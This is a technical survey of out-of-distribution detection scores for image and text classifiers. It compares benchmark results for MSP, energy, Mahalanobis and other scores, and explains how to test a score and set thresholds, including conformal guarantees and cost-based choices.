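The best score depends on the network, on its training and on how the novel inputs differ from the familiar ones. Liu and colleagues compared MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score in 2020 on two networks of the same type, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. These are the FPR95 figures, for which lower is better:

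| Novel images | CIFAR-10: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100: MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 83.3% | 79.4% | 39.4% |
| House numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% | 12.9% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 57.5% |
| Places365 scenes | 59.5% | 40.1% | 68.6% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 66.5% | 35.3% | 91.2% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 52.2% | 27.6% | 42.6% | 82.4% | 79.5% | 21.2% |
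| iSUN scenes, shrunk | 56.0% | 33.7% | 44.2% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 26.1% |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 37.1% | 80.4% | 73.6% | 54.0% |

On CIFAR-10, energy has the lowest average FPR95, but the Mahalanobis score has the higher average AUROC, 93.3% against 91.9%.

The two scores differ more on individual rows than on average. Textures and house numbers contain patterns that are rare in photographs of animals and vehicles. The Mahalanobis score responds to unusual features in any direction, while energy depends only on the directions that the class weights use, so it can miss these patterns. A street or a bedroom has ordinary colours and edges but no object from a known class, so its features may be unremarkable while all its logits stay small, which energy can detect. This interpretation fits every CIFAR-10 row.

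It doesn't fit the shrunken scenes on CIFAR-100. The two LSUN rows use the same collection of photographs prepared differently, yet the Mahalanobis score accepted 91.2% of the cropped images and only 21.2% of the shrunken ones. It probably detected traces of the resizing rather than the scenes. Without the two shrunken sets, the averages on CIFAR-100 are 70.3% for energy and 69.2% for Mahalanobis, so nearly all of the 20-point lead comes from those sets.

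### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein tested 16 scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers in 2025, using five sets of novel images. Average FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 53.0% for energy, 42.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 34.9% for the Mahalanobis score with features scaled to length one. The unit-length version beat both MSP and energy on all 44 networks, though not on every set of images.

MSP and energy have almost the same average, but they rarely perform alike on the same network. Much of the difference goes with pretraining. Ten architectures appear in the results twice, once pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and once trained on ImageNet alone. Averaging over those ten pairs gives:

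| Score | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet alone |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 39.3% | 69.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 34.8% | 49.4% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 28.4% | 43.3% |

Pretraining helps every score, but energy most. Energy beats MSP by eight points with pretraining and loses to it by nine without. The pairs may also differ in other parts of their training, so pretraining may not be the whole cause. Some of the gain may also be unfair, because SSB-hard, one of the five test sets, takes its novel classes from ImageNet-21k, and a network pretrained on that dataset may already have learned to recognise them.

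Energy beat the plain Mahalanobis score on only 12 of the 44 networks. Eleven of those were pretrained on a larger dataset, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained contrastively.

The kind of novelty matters here as well. SSB-hard and NINCO contain near-OOD classes, and the other sets are easier. Here are the FPR95 figures for two transformers, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

| Novel images | SwinV2-B: energy | Mahalanobis | Unit length | DeiT3-B: energy | Mahalanobis | Unit length |
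|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 47.8% | 81.4% | 62.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| NINCO | 38.3% | 58.2% | 31.3% | 55.9% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| Textures | 50.9% | 41.5% | 28.7% | 63.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.3% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| iNaturalist | 13.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 45.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% |

Distances have their clearest advantage on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. On SSB-hard, energy beats even the unit-length score by 14 points with SwinV2-B but trails it slightly with DeiT3-B. Someone who expects novel classes very similar to the known ones therefore has less reason to prefer a distance.

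Energy isn't always better than MSP for such classes, though. Li, Lu and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of new classes. With a ResNet-50, MSP accepted 77.4% of them and energy 77.8%. With the smaller ResNet-18, the figures were 83.2% and 84.5%.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. In Müller and Hein's tests on CIFAR-100, the best score on a ResNet-18 had an average FPR95 of 72.9%. A small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k lowered this to 52.2% with plain MSP and 18.6% with the unit-length Mahalanobis score.

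### Two ResNet-50s with opposite results

The sharpest reversal in Müller and Hein's results involves two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy:

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 54.0% | 47.3% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

A random score has an FPR95 of 95%, so energy is useless on the first network and the Mahalanobis score on the second.

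The plain Mahalanobis score probably fails on the contrastive model because it uses the lengths of the feature vectors, which the training loss doesn't normally control. Supervised contrastive training pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes other classes away, but it normally scales the vectors to length one before comparing them. Scaling the features to length one for the Mahalanobis score as well cut its FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, which strongly suggests that the lengths caused the failure.

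Müller and Hein do not explain why energy fails on the first ResNet-50, but the training recipe may be the cause. The network's accuracy is 80.9%, compared with about 76% for the original ResNet-50 recipe, which suggests a newer recipe with strong regularisation. Such recipes often change the logits used to compute energy. ReAct, which caps large features before computing energy, did slightly worse than energy alone on this network, with an FPR95 of 99.4%.

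### Fifty-six ways to train the same network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training by testing 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers and eight sets of novel images. The classifiers were all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, including data augmentation, contrastive learning, adversarial training and newer training schedules.

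Averaged over all the scores, the common assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting novelty held only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original recipe. Below that level, mostly among adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, or practically zero, though AUROC fell markedly for some individual scores as accuracy rose.

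A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects novelty, as two augmentation methods show. AugMix trains on a mixture of several distorted versions of an image and keeps the image's label. MixUp blends two images and their labels. Both networks had an accuracy of about 77.6%, but average AUROC over the 21 scores was 89.7% with AugMix and 84.1% with MixUp.

Blended labels probably hurt because they teach the network not to favour any class too strongly. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including MixUp and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), made the largest logits more alike across images and compressed the features. Familiar and novel images then overlapped more, and scores that rely on the outputs or on particular activation patterns worsened the most.

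In the same study, the kind of novelty accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. Another 21% came from how well particular scores suited particular recipes (the interaction between the two), far more than came from either recipe or score alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all the scores struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

SCALE, which multiplies the features before computing energy, had the best average rank, and ASH was also near the top. Both did best or nearly best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop such methods. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations at many layers with those in training, ranked second and varied less across recipes.

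ASH shows how much a ranking can depend on the networks tested. It did well across these 56 ResNets, but its average FPR95 across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers was 90.7%, the worst of the 16 scores they tested. Krumpl and colleagues tuned its pruning percentage for each network using novel images, which may have improved its results on the ResNets.

For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score. The relative Mahalanobis score needs checking on each network, because on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy it had an FPR95 of 62.5%, 13 points worse than the plain Mahalanobis score.

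### How classification errors affect the ranking

MSP is low for many familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so it confuses them with novel ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by computing AUROC separately for familiar images with correct and incorrect labels:

| Score | Correct images against novel | Incorrect images against novel | Correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
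| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The last column measures how well each score detects the classifier's own errors. MSP is by far the best at this, and GRAM is no better than guessing. GRAM is therefore the purer novelty score, because familiar images that the classifier mislabels don't score as more novel than those it labels correctly.

Classifier accuracy can therefore change which score wins. If a share $a$ of the familiar images have correct labels, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

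$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

If the figures in the table stayed the same as accuracy changed, MSP would have an AUROC of 89.6% at 95% accuracy, and nearest neighbours would have 88.9%. At 76% accuracy, MSP would drop to 85.2% and nearest neighbours only to 87.9%. Their AUROCs would be equal at about 91% accuracy.

This may partly explain why logit-based scores do worse as the number of classes grows. Liu and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 5% of test images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 24% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. MSP also falls when the classifier splits the probability among similar classes.

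### Architecture and distance of the novelty

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the architecture, the classes and how far the novel inputs were from the familiar data together. The study, since revised, compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The familiar data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels. They trained VGG-13 in three ways, one with ordinary cross-entropy and two with losses that also train the network to indicate when its prediction is uncertain. Each combination of network and training method had five runs.

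They divided the novel data sets into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A data set's group depends on the familiar data. House numbers, for instance, are in the middle group for the CIFAR classifiers but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

Their main metric, AUGRC, simulates a system that accepts inputs in order from highest score to lowest. It measures the share of all inputs that the system has accepted and labelled wrongly at each stage, then averages these shares. Every accepted novel input counts as an error. The novelty tests leave out familiar images that the classifier mislabels, so the confusion between errors and novelty doesn't affect those results.

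Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of leading scores instead of single winners because small differences between scores can arise by chance. They rank the scores in each test and use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If so, they compare the scores in pairs and group those that are not statistically distinguishable from the winner. When they used a stricter pairwise test, the groups kept all their members but also gained others, so a score's inclusion in a group is better evidence than its exclusion.

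| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Catching ordinary errors | MSP, GEN, learned confidence | MSP, GEN |
| Near novelty | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Middle distance | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far novelty | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

GEN is similar to entropy and uses the softmax probabilities. CTM is the cosine of the angle between an input's features and the nearest class mean, and fDBD measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide combines energy with similarity to training examples. Residual, the reconstruction errors and part of ViM measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the patterns in the training features. pNML estimates how easily refitting the last layer could give the input any label.

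On VGG-13, energy worked well for near novelty, but measures of angle and distance outperformed it as the novelty became more distant. The ranking did not shift this way on the ViT, where scores based on what lies outside the main feature directions were among the best however distant the novelty was.

The Mahalanobis score was rarely among the best on these smaller data sets. Scaling features to length one improved it in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but usually not enough to put it among the best. On ImageNet, the unit-length version was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, and the plain version was best in 6%. Müller and Hein got better results from the unit-length score on CIFAR-100, where it had the lowest average FPR95 on seven of eight networks. They compared it with fewer scores and used different novel images, so both findings can be right.

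Switching from AUGRC to FPR95 rarely changed which scores did best. The best score under AUGRC was also in the leading group under FPR95 in 83% of the 48 novelty tests, although more scores tied under FPR95.

MSP's lead at catching errors held for both architectures, in agreement with the earlier study by Jaeger and colleagues.

### Neural collapse as a partial explanation

When a classifier trains for long enough, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point. This is called neural collapse. After subtracting the average of all the features, the class means also become equally long and equally far apart, and each class's weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as its mean. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of these means approaches $-1/(K-1)$.

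Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use eight measurements of collapse. One compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse. The value approaches zero as the classes collapse. Another measurement, which compares the weights with the class means, ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 on VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 on the fine-tuned ViTs, so the ViTs were much further from collapse.

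An idealised example shows why this could affect the ranking. Suppose a ten-class network has collapsed completely, and each familiar image has a logit of 10 for its own class and −1.1 for each of the others. Each logit is then proportional to the length of the feature vector, measured from the overall mean, times its cosine with a class mean. Two novel inputs have features that point halfway between two class means, but one vector is three times as long as the other:

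| Features | Largest logit | Energy score | Cosine with nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a class mean (familiar) | 10 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Midpoint of two class means | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.67 |
| Same direction, three times as long | 13.3 | 14.0 | 0.67 |

Energy and the cosine both identify the shorter novel vector, but only the cosine identifies the longer one, because energy rises with length. If far novelties more often produce long feature vectors, this would explain why CTM overtakes energy on VGG-13 as novelties become more distant. Without collapse, familiar images have cosines well below 1 and the weights no longer follow the class means, so CTM has less of an advantage.

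Collapse may also hurt the Mahalanobis score. Features often collapse on the training images but not on new ones, so the training covariance can understate how much the features of new images of familiar kinds vary. If it understates this more in some directions than in others, the distance gives those directions too much weight. Keeping only the main feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional networks, which fits this explanation, but the score still ranked below the best ones.

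Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the link more generally by checking whether networks with similar collapse measurements also had similar score rankings. The correlations were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the ViT. They remained significant after allowing for accuracy, but a correlation cannot show that collapse caused the rankings.

They then trained a model to recommend scores from a network's collapse measurements, without any novel images. The model was trained on VGG-13 and made recommendations for ResNet-18, usually about eight of the 22 scores. The best recommended score was closer to the best available one than CTM, the strongest single choice, was. Its shortfall in AUGRC was 55% smaller for near novelties and 80% smaller for far ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a user would still have to choose among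 the recommended scores. Random lists of the same length did worse in this test, but they did about as well on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs. So far, the measurements are useful for recommending scores only when the model is trained and used on closely related convolutional networks.

Deliberately increasing collapse has given mixed results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2025 study by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved novelty detection but made the network generalise less well to new data. Ray, however, found that CenterLoss, an extra training loss that pulls features towards their class mean, hurts detection. A network trained to pull familiar images towards the class means may do the same to novel ones, which could explain Ray's result.

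### Medical images

Results from everyday photographs do not carry over well to medicine. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical tasks and found that the scores that work best on photographs were likely to be poor choices there. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based scores perform best on the OpenMIBOOD benchmark.

One classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue on microscope slides. Another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. For the brain classifier, near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, and far-OOD scans show the heart or abdomen.

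The benchmark also includes familiar classes recorded under new conditions, such as brain scans from a different scanner and surgery videos with smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a medical system should detect these changes, because training data are often scarce and the classifier may perform poorly under the new conditions. This differs from the usual aim of finding new classes, and it probably favours scores based on features over those based on logits. A scan from a new scanner may have unusual features but still show clear signs of Alzheimer's disease, and so produce a large logit.

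Early layers may be especially useful for detecting such changes, which would fit the large gains of the multi-layer score PRISM on endoscopy videos and microscope slides.

### Text classifiers

For text, the older evidence favours the Mahalanobis score. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) fine-tuned language models to classify film reviews, questions and newsgroup posts, and tested them on text from other sources. The Mahalanobis score did best on average, and far better than MSP. Its average false-alarm rate, a measure similar to FPR95, was 7.3%, and adding a contrastive loss to the training cut this to 1.7%. Novel text was hardest to detect when the familiar data were newsgroup posts, which cover many subjects.

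These low error rates don't extend to every text task. Li, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the logit-based scores they tried misclassified most of the novel text as familiar.

Detecting unsafe text is harder still. *Trust The Typical* (2026) treated safe text as familiar and unsafe text as novel. Energy had AUROCs between 46% and 59%, close to guessing. The nearest-neighbour score reached about 80% to 84% on tests of toxic language, but FPR95 was typically above 80% for this score, energy and Mahalanobis alike. A fairly high AUROC can go with such a poor FPR95 if a few familiar texts score very low, because the threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of familiar texts. Unsafe requests can also use ordinary words on ordinary subjects, so they need not resemble a new topic.

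### Which score to try first

The table gives a starting point for each situation. "Strong" means the result held across many networks, "moderate" means it held across several tests but few kinds of network, and "weak" means it comes from one network or one study with limited comparisons.

| Model and expected novelty | Score to try first | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, mixed novelties | Mahalanobis with unit-length features | Beat MSP and energy on all 44 networks of Müller and Hein | Strong |
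| ImageNet classifier pretrained on a larger collection, very similar new classes | Unit-length Mahalanobis and energy, compared directly | Energy won by 14 points on SSB-hard with SwinV2-B and lost narrowly with DeiT3-B | Weak |
| ResNet-50 with the original recipe | SCALE | Best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues, and near its best on this recipe, but tuned on novel images | Moderate |
| Heavily regularised ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours or GRAM | Distances and feature statistics varied less across 56 recipes | Moderate |
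| Network with supervised contrastive training | Unit-length Mahalanobis | FPR95 of 44.5%, against 95.5% without scaling | Weak |
| Small convolutional network, near novelty | Energy or maximum logit | Repeated leaders on VGG-13 in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Moderate |
| Small convolutional network, far novelty | CTM or fDBD | Leaders on VGG-13 across three training methods | Moderate |
| ViT fine-tuned on a small data set | ViM or unit-length Mahalanobis | Residual-based scores led in one study, and unit-length Mahalanobis in another | Moderate |
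| Medical images | A feature-based score, including early layers | Three tasks in Gutbrod and colleagues, and PRISM's gains | Moderate |
| Text classifier, text from another source | Mahalanobis | Best average in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* | Weak |
| Unsafe text | None of the standard scores | FPR95 typically above 80% in *Trust The Typical* | Moderate |
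| Any image classifier, wrong labels on familiar inputs | MSP | Led on both architectures of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, and far ahead of nearest neighbours and GRAM across 56 ResNets | Strong |

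## Testing a score and setting its threshold

A score that did well on another network still needs to be tested on the classifier that will use it, with novel inputs like those the system may encounter. It then needs a threshold below which the system rejects an input.

### The test in order

1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the score. Split them into three groups, for comparing scores, for setting the threshold and for a final check.
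2. Collect several kinds of novel input, such as close relatives of the known classes, unrelated objects and pictures from a different camera. Look at each image and remove any that show a known class.
3. Split the novel data by class. Use some classes to tune settings such as ReAct's cap, and keep the rest for the test. Splitting by image would put the same novelty on both sides.
4. Add simple synthetic images, such as plain black, plain white and noise.
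5. Compute AUROC and FPR95 for each kind of novelty separately, and look at these figures before any average.
6. Fix the threshold on familiar inputs alone, then check on the last group how many it refuses.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) provide the 17 synthetic tests for step 4 in *In or Out?* and suggest keeping the results out of the average. The plain Mahalanobis score failed many of these tests on some networks. A small change of colour can affect the result. On one pretrained ViT, the ViM score accepted no black images, 46% of grey ones and every white one. A faulty or covered camera could produce any of these images.

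A detector that does well on average can also fail on particular classes of real photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO test set from 64 novel classes. The detector with the best average, a ViT with the plain Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's sea lion and bagel classes.

Results for a single class are noisy, however. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the standard error of FPR95 on $n$ novel images is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. NINCO has about 92 images per class, so the standard error can be as high as about 5 points. A three-point gap between two scores on one class is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

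### Familiar images in the novel test set

Many popular test sets would not survive step 2. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several sets that researchers use as novelties for ImageNet classifiers. These are the shares that showed an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases:

| Test set | Familiar images |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
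| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps are visible in the labels, such as the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Others depend on the individual image, as with the "striped" class in Textures, which often shows zebras, an ImageNet class.

If a share $c$ of the test set is familiar, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the truly novel ones, the measured FPR95 is

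$$c\,a + (1 - c)\,f$$

With $c = 0.595$, as in Places, a strong detector that accepts 95% of the familiar images and 10% of the novel ones accepts 60.6% overall. A weaker one that misses half-hidden familiar objects might accept 60% of the familiar images and 20% of the novel ones, which gives 43.8%. The weaker detector appears better although it accepts twice as many novel images.

The effect on real detectors is large. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from their Species sample, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score.

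This also casts doubt on energy's 14-point lead over the unit-length Mahalanobis score on SSB-hard with SwinV2-B. Even a perfect detector could get about 40% on that set, and energy got 47.8%. Part of energy's lead may come from refusing familiar objects, which is scored as correct when the test set is contaminated with them.

The validation set for the known classes can also contain novelties. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. They found 655 that show something outside ImageNet's classes, including a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". These make up 1.3% of the validation set, so they can shift a threshold only slightly. They are very hard to detect as novel, though. One large transformer, using the best of 21 scores for each set, accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO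 images. People had already mistaken every one for a known class, so the set measures performance on lookalikes more than on typical novelties.

### Rankings that change with the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared scores on 16 pairs of familiar and novel data sets, training every network in the same way. One of the scores was ODIN, which takes the top softmax probability at a high temperature after slightly altering the image. They repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training data, and again with settings tuned on novel samples:

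| Pairs on which Mahalanobis wins | All training data | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Against ODIN, no novel data for tuning | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Against ODIN, both tuned on novel data | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Against MSP, no novel data for tuning | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Against MSP, Mahalanobis tuned on novel data | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the fall in the right-hand column to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few images. The last two rows show that, with little training data, Mahalanobis does worse than MSP on most pairs unless it is tuned on novel samples, in which case it does better on most. The untuned row is the relevant one for anyone who will not have such samples in practice.

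### Does a benchmark ranking carry over to deployment?

Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, tested nine scores on CLIP, keeping the image network unchanged while they changed the task. In one task the familiar images came from 100 ImageNet classes. In the other they showed five types of tissue under a microscope, and the novelties were three other types. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Score | ImageNet classes, iNaturalist | Tissue, new types | Tissue, new types, other scanners |
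|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.9% | 29.9% | 34.9% |
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% | 67.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Anyone who chose energy for its results on photographs would have done worse than guessing on the new tissue types. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 29.9% would raise the AUROC to 70.1%, but finding out that the score needs reversing requires novel data.

SABRE, the method that Wisell and Sekeh propose, uses a small labelled sample of familiar and novel images from the new setting. It measures each score's AUROC $A$ on the sample and gives the score a weight of $\max(0, 2A - 1)$, so a score no better than guessing counts for nothing. Language models then decide which scores to compute for each image, up to a budget of three. On the new tissue types, the results were:

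| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All nine scores, equal weights | 68.6% |
| All nine scores, measured weights | 78.7% |
| Random choice of scores, measured weights | 76.6% |
| SABRE | 76.3% |
| Best single score | 79.9% |

The language models did not improve accuracy here, since choosing at random did as well. The gain came from measuring the scores on local data, and 50 labelled images were enough for that. With 25 familiar and 25 novel images, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a score at 80% from one at 30%, but not to identify the better of two good scores.

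However, the labelled novelties were of the same three tissue types as those in the test. The experiment therefore shows how to choose a score for a known type of novelty, but gives little evidence about a fourth type. A published ranking is useful for drawing up a shortlist, and a small local test can then remove the scores that fail badly.

### From a threshold to a workload

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its FPR95 is 35%:

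| Inputs | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 familiar | 495 | 9,405 |
| 100 novel | 65 | 35 |

The detector raises 560 alarms, of which 65 (11.6%) are true, and misses 35 novel inputs. Even a score that caught all 100 novel inputs would raise 595 alarms at this threshold, only 16.8% of them true, because the 495 false alarms depend only on the threshold. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are.

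The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $r(x)$ again be the ratio of familiar to novel density, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are familiar. If a missed novelty costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm $C_{\text{alarm}}$, the expected cost is lowest when the system refuses every input with

$$r(x) < \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{miss}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

The costs appear only on the right-hand side, so they affect the threshold but not the ideal ranking, as Paplhám and colleagues also point out.

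To see how far the threshold moves, assume that familiar and novel scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give the FPR95 of 35%. The last two columns give the total cost, counting one false alarm as 1:

| Familiar inputs refused | False alarms | Novelties missed | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 86 | 870 | 8,610 |
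| 1% | 99 | 62 | 719 | 6,299 |
| 5% | 495 | 35 | 845 | 3,995 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 12 | 2,100 | 3,180 |

The exact optimum is to refuse 1.6% of familiar inputs in the first case and 16% in the second. The customary 5% suits neither.

This calculation requires data on how novel inputs score and how often they arrive. Without novel data, one can still choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes. If staff can review 200 of 10,000 inputs a day, for instance, the threshold should reject about 2% of familiar ones. It then makes sense to compare scores at that false-alarm rate as well as by AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, found that a detector can separate normal from abnormal situations well even when its score is slow to cross the calibrated threshold.

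### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A conformal threshold turns the set-aside familiar inputs into a guarantee about false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new input $x$ the value

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs that score no higher than } x}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs. The system refuses $x$ if $u(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, it refuses $x$ if at most 49 of them score as low or lower. If $x$ is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. This holds for any score and any distribution of familiar data. But $u(x)$ can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration inputs.

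The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. The true rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution around 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for 99 calibration inputs, 0.7 for 999 and 0.2 for 9,999. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this by drawing 53 calibration sets from a large collection of images of house numbers. The false-alarm rates varied much as the theory predicts.

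A threshold that refuses fewer inputs can protect against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, setting the threshold at the 41st-lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the true rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

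The guarantee also requires calibration inputs and new familiar inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera, a change of season or calibrating on the training data can violate this requirement. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, because the features of new familiar inputs had different variances. At that rate, the example above would have about 960 false alarms instead of 495.

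A conformal threshold promises nothing about novel inputs. A score that assigns random numbers meets the guarantee perfectly and catches 5% of novelties.

It also doesn't ensure that most alarms are true. Bates and colleagues prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the values $u(x)$ of a batch keeps the share of familiar inputs among those flagged to at most $\alpha$ on average. With $m$ inputs, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest values. Under the normal distributions used for the cost table, however, keeping false alarms to 10% of all alarms would catch only about two of the 100 novelties, and it would take about 50,000 calibration inputs to produce small enough values of $u(x)$.

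Reviewing inputs after deployment gives better information. *ASAT* (2025) describes a system that uses human labels to update both the score and the threshold while controlling false alarms. Reviewers should also see a random sample of accepted inputs, because reviewing only the refused ones would miss any novel inputs that were accepted.

### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that adjusting scores or thresholds cannot fix the basic approach. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known class fits, but a novel input may not cause any. Feature-based scores measure distance using features the network learned for telling known classes apart, and training did not require it to learn what distinguishes novel inputs from those classes.

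To measure how much information the features lack for separating familiar from novel inputs, researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both and treated its error rate as the lowest any feature-based score could reach. Even with features from a very large pretrained transformer, the classifier's AUROC on new classes of photographs was below 95%. Standard scores did considerably worse. Using the novel data to choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap, but a real system would not have that data.

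They also found problems with the usual remedies. A network trained on cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "anything else" class recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers cut its accuracy on distorted familiar images by more than 10%. Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights does not help either, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs remain just as possible.

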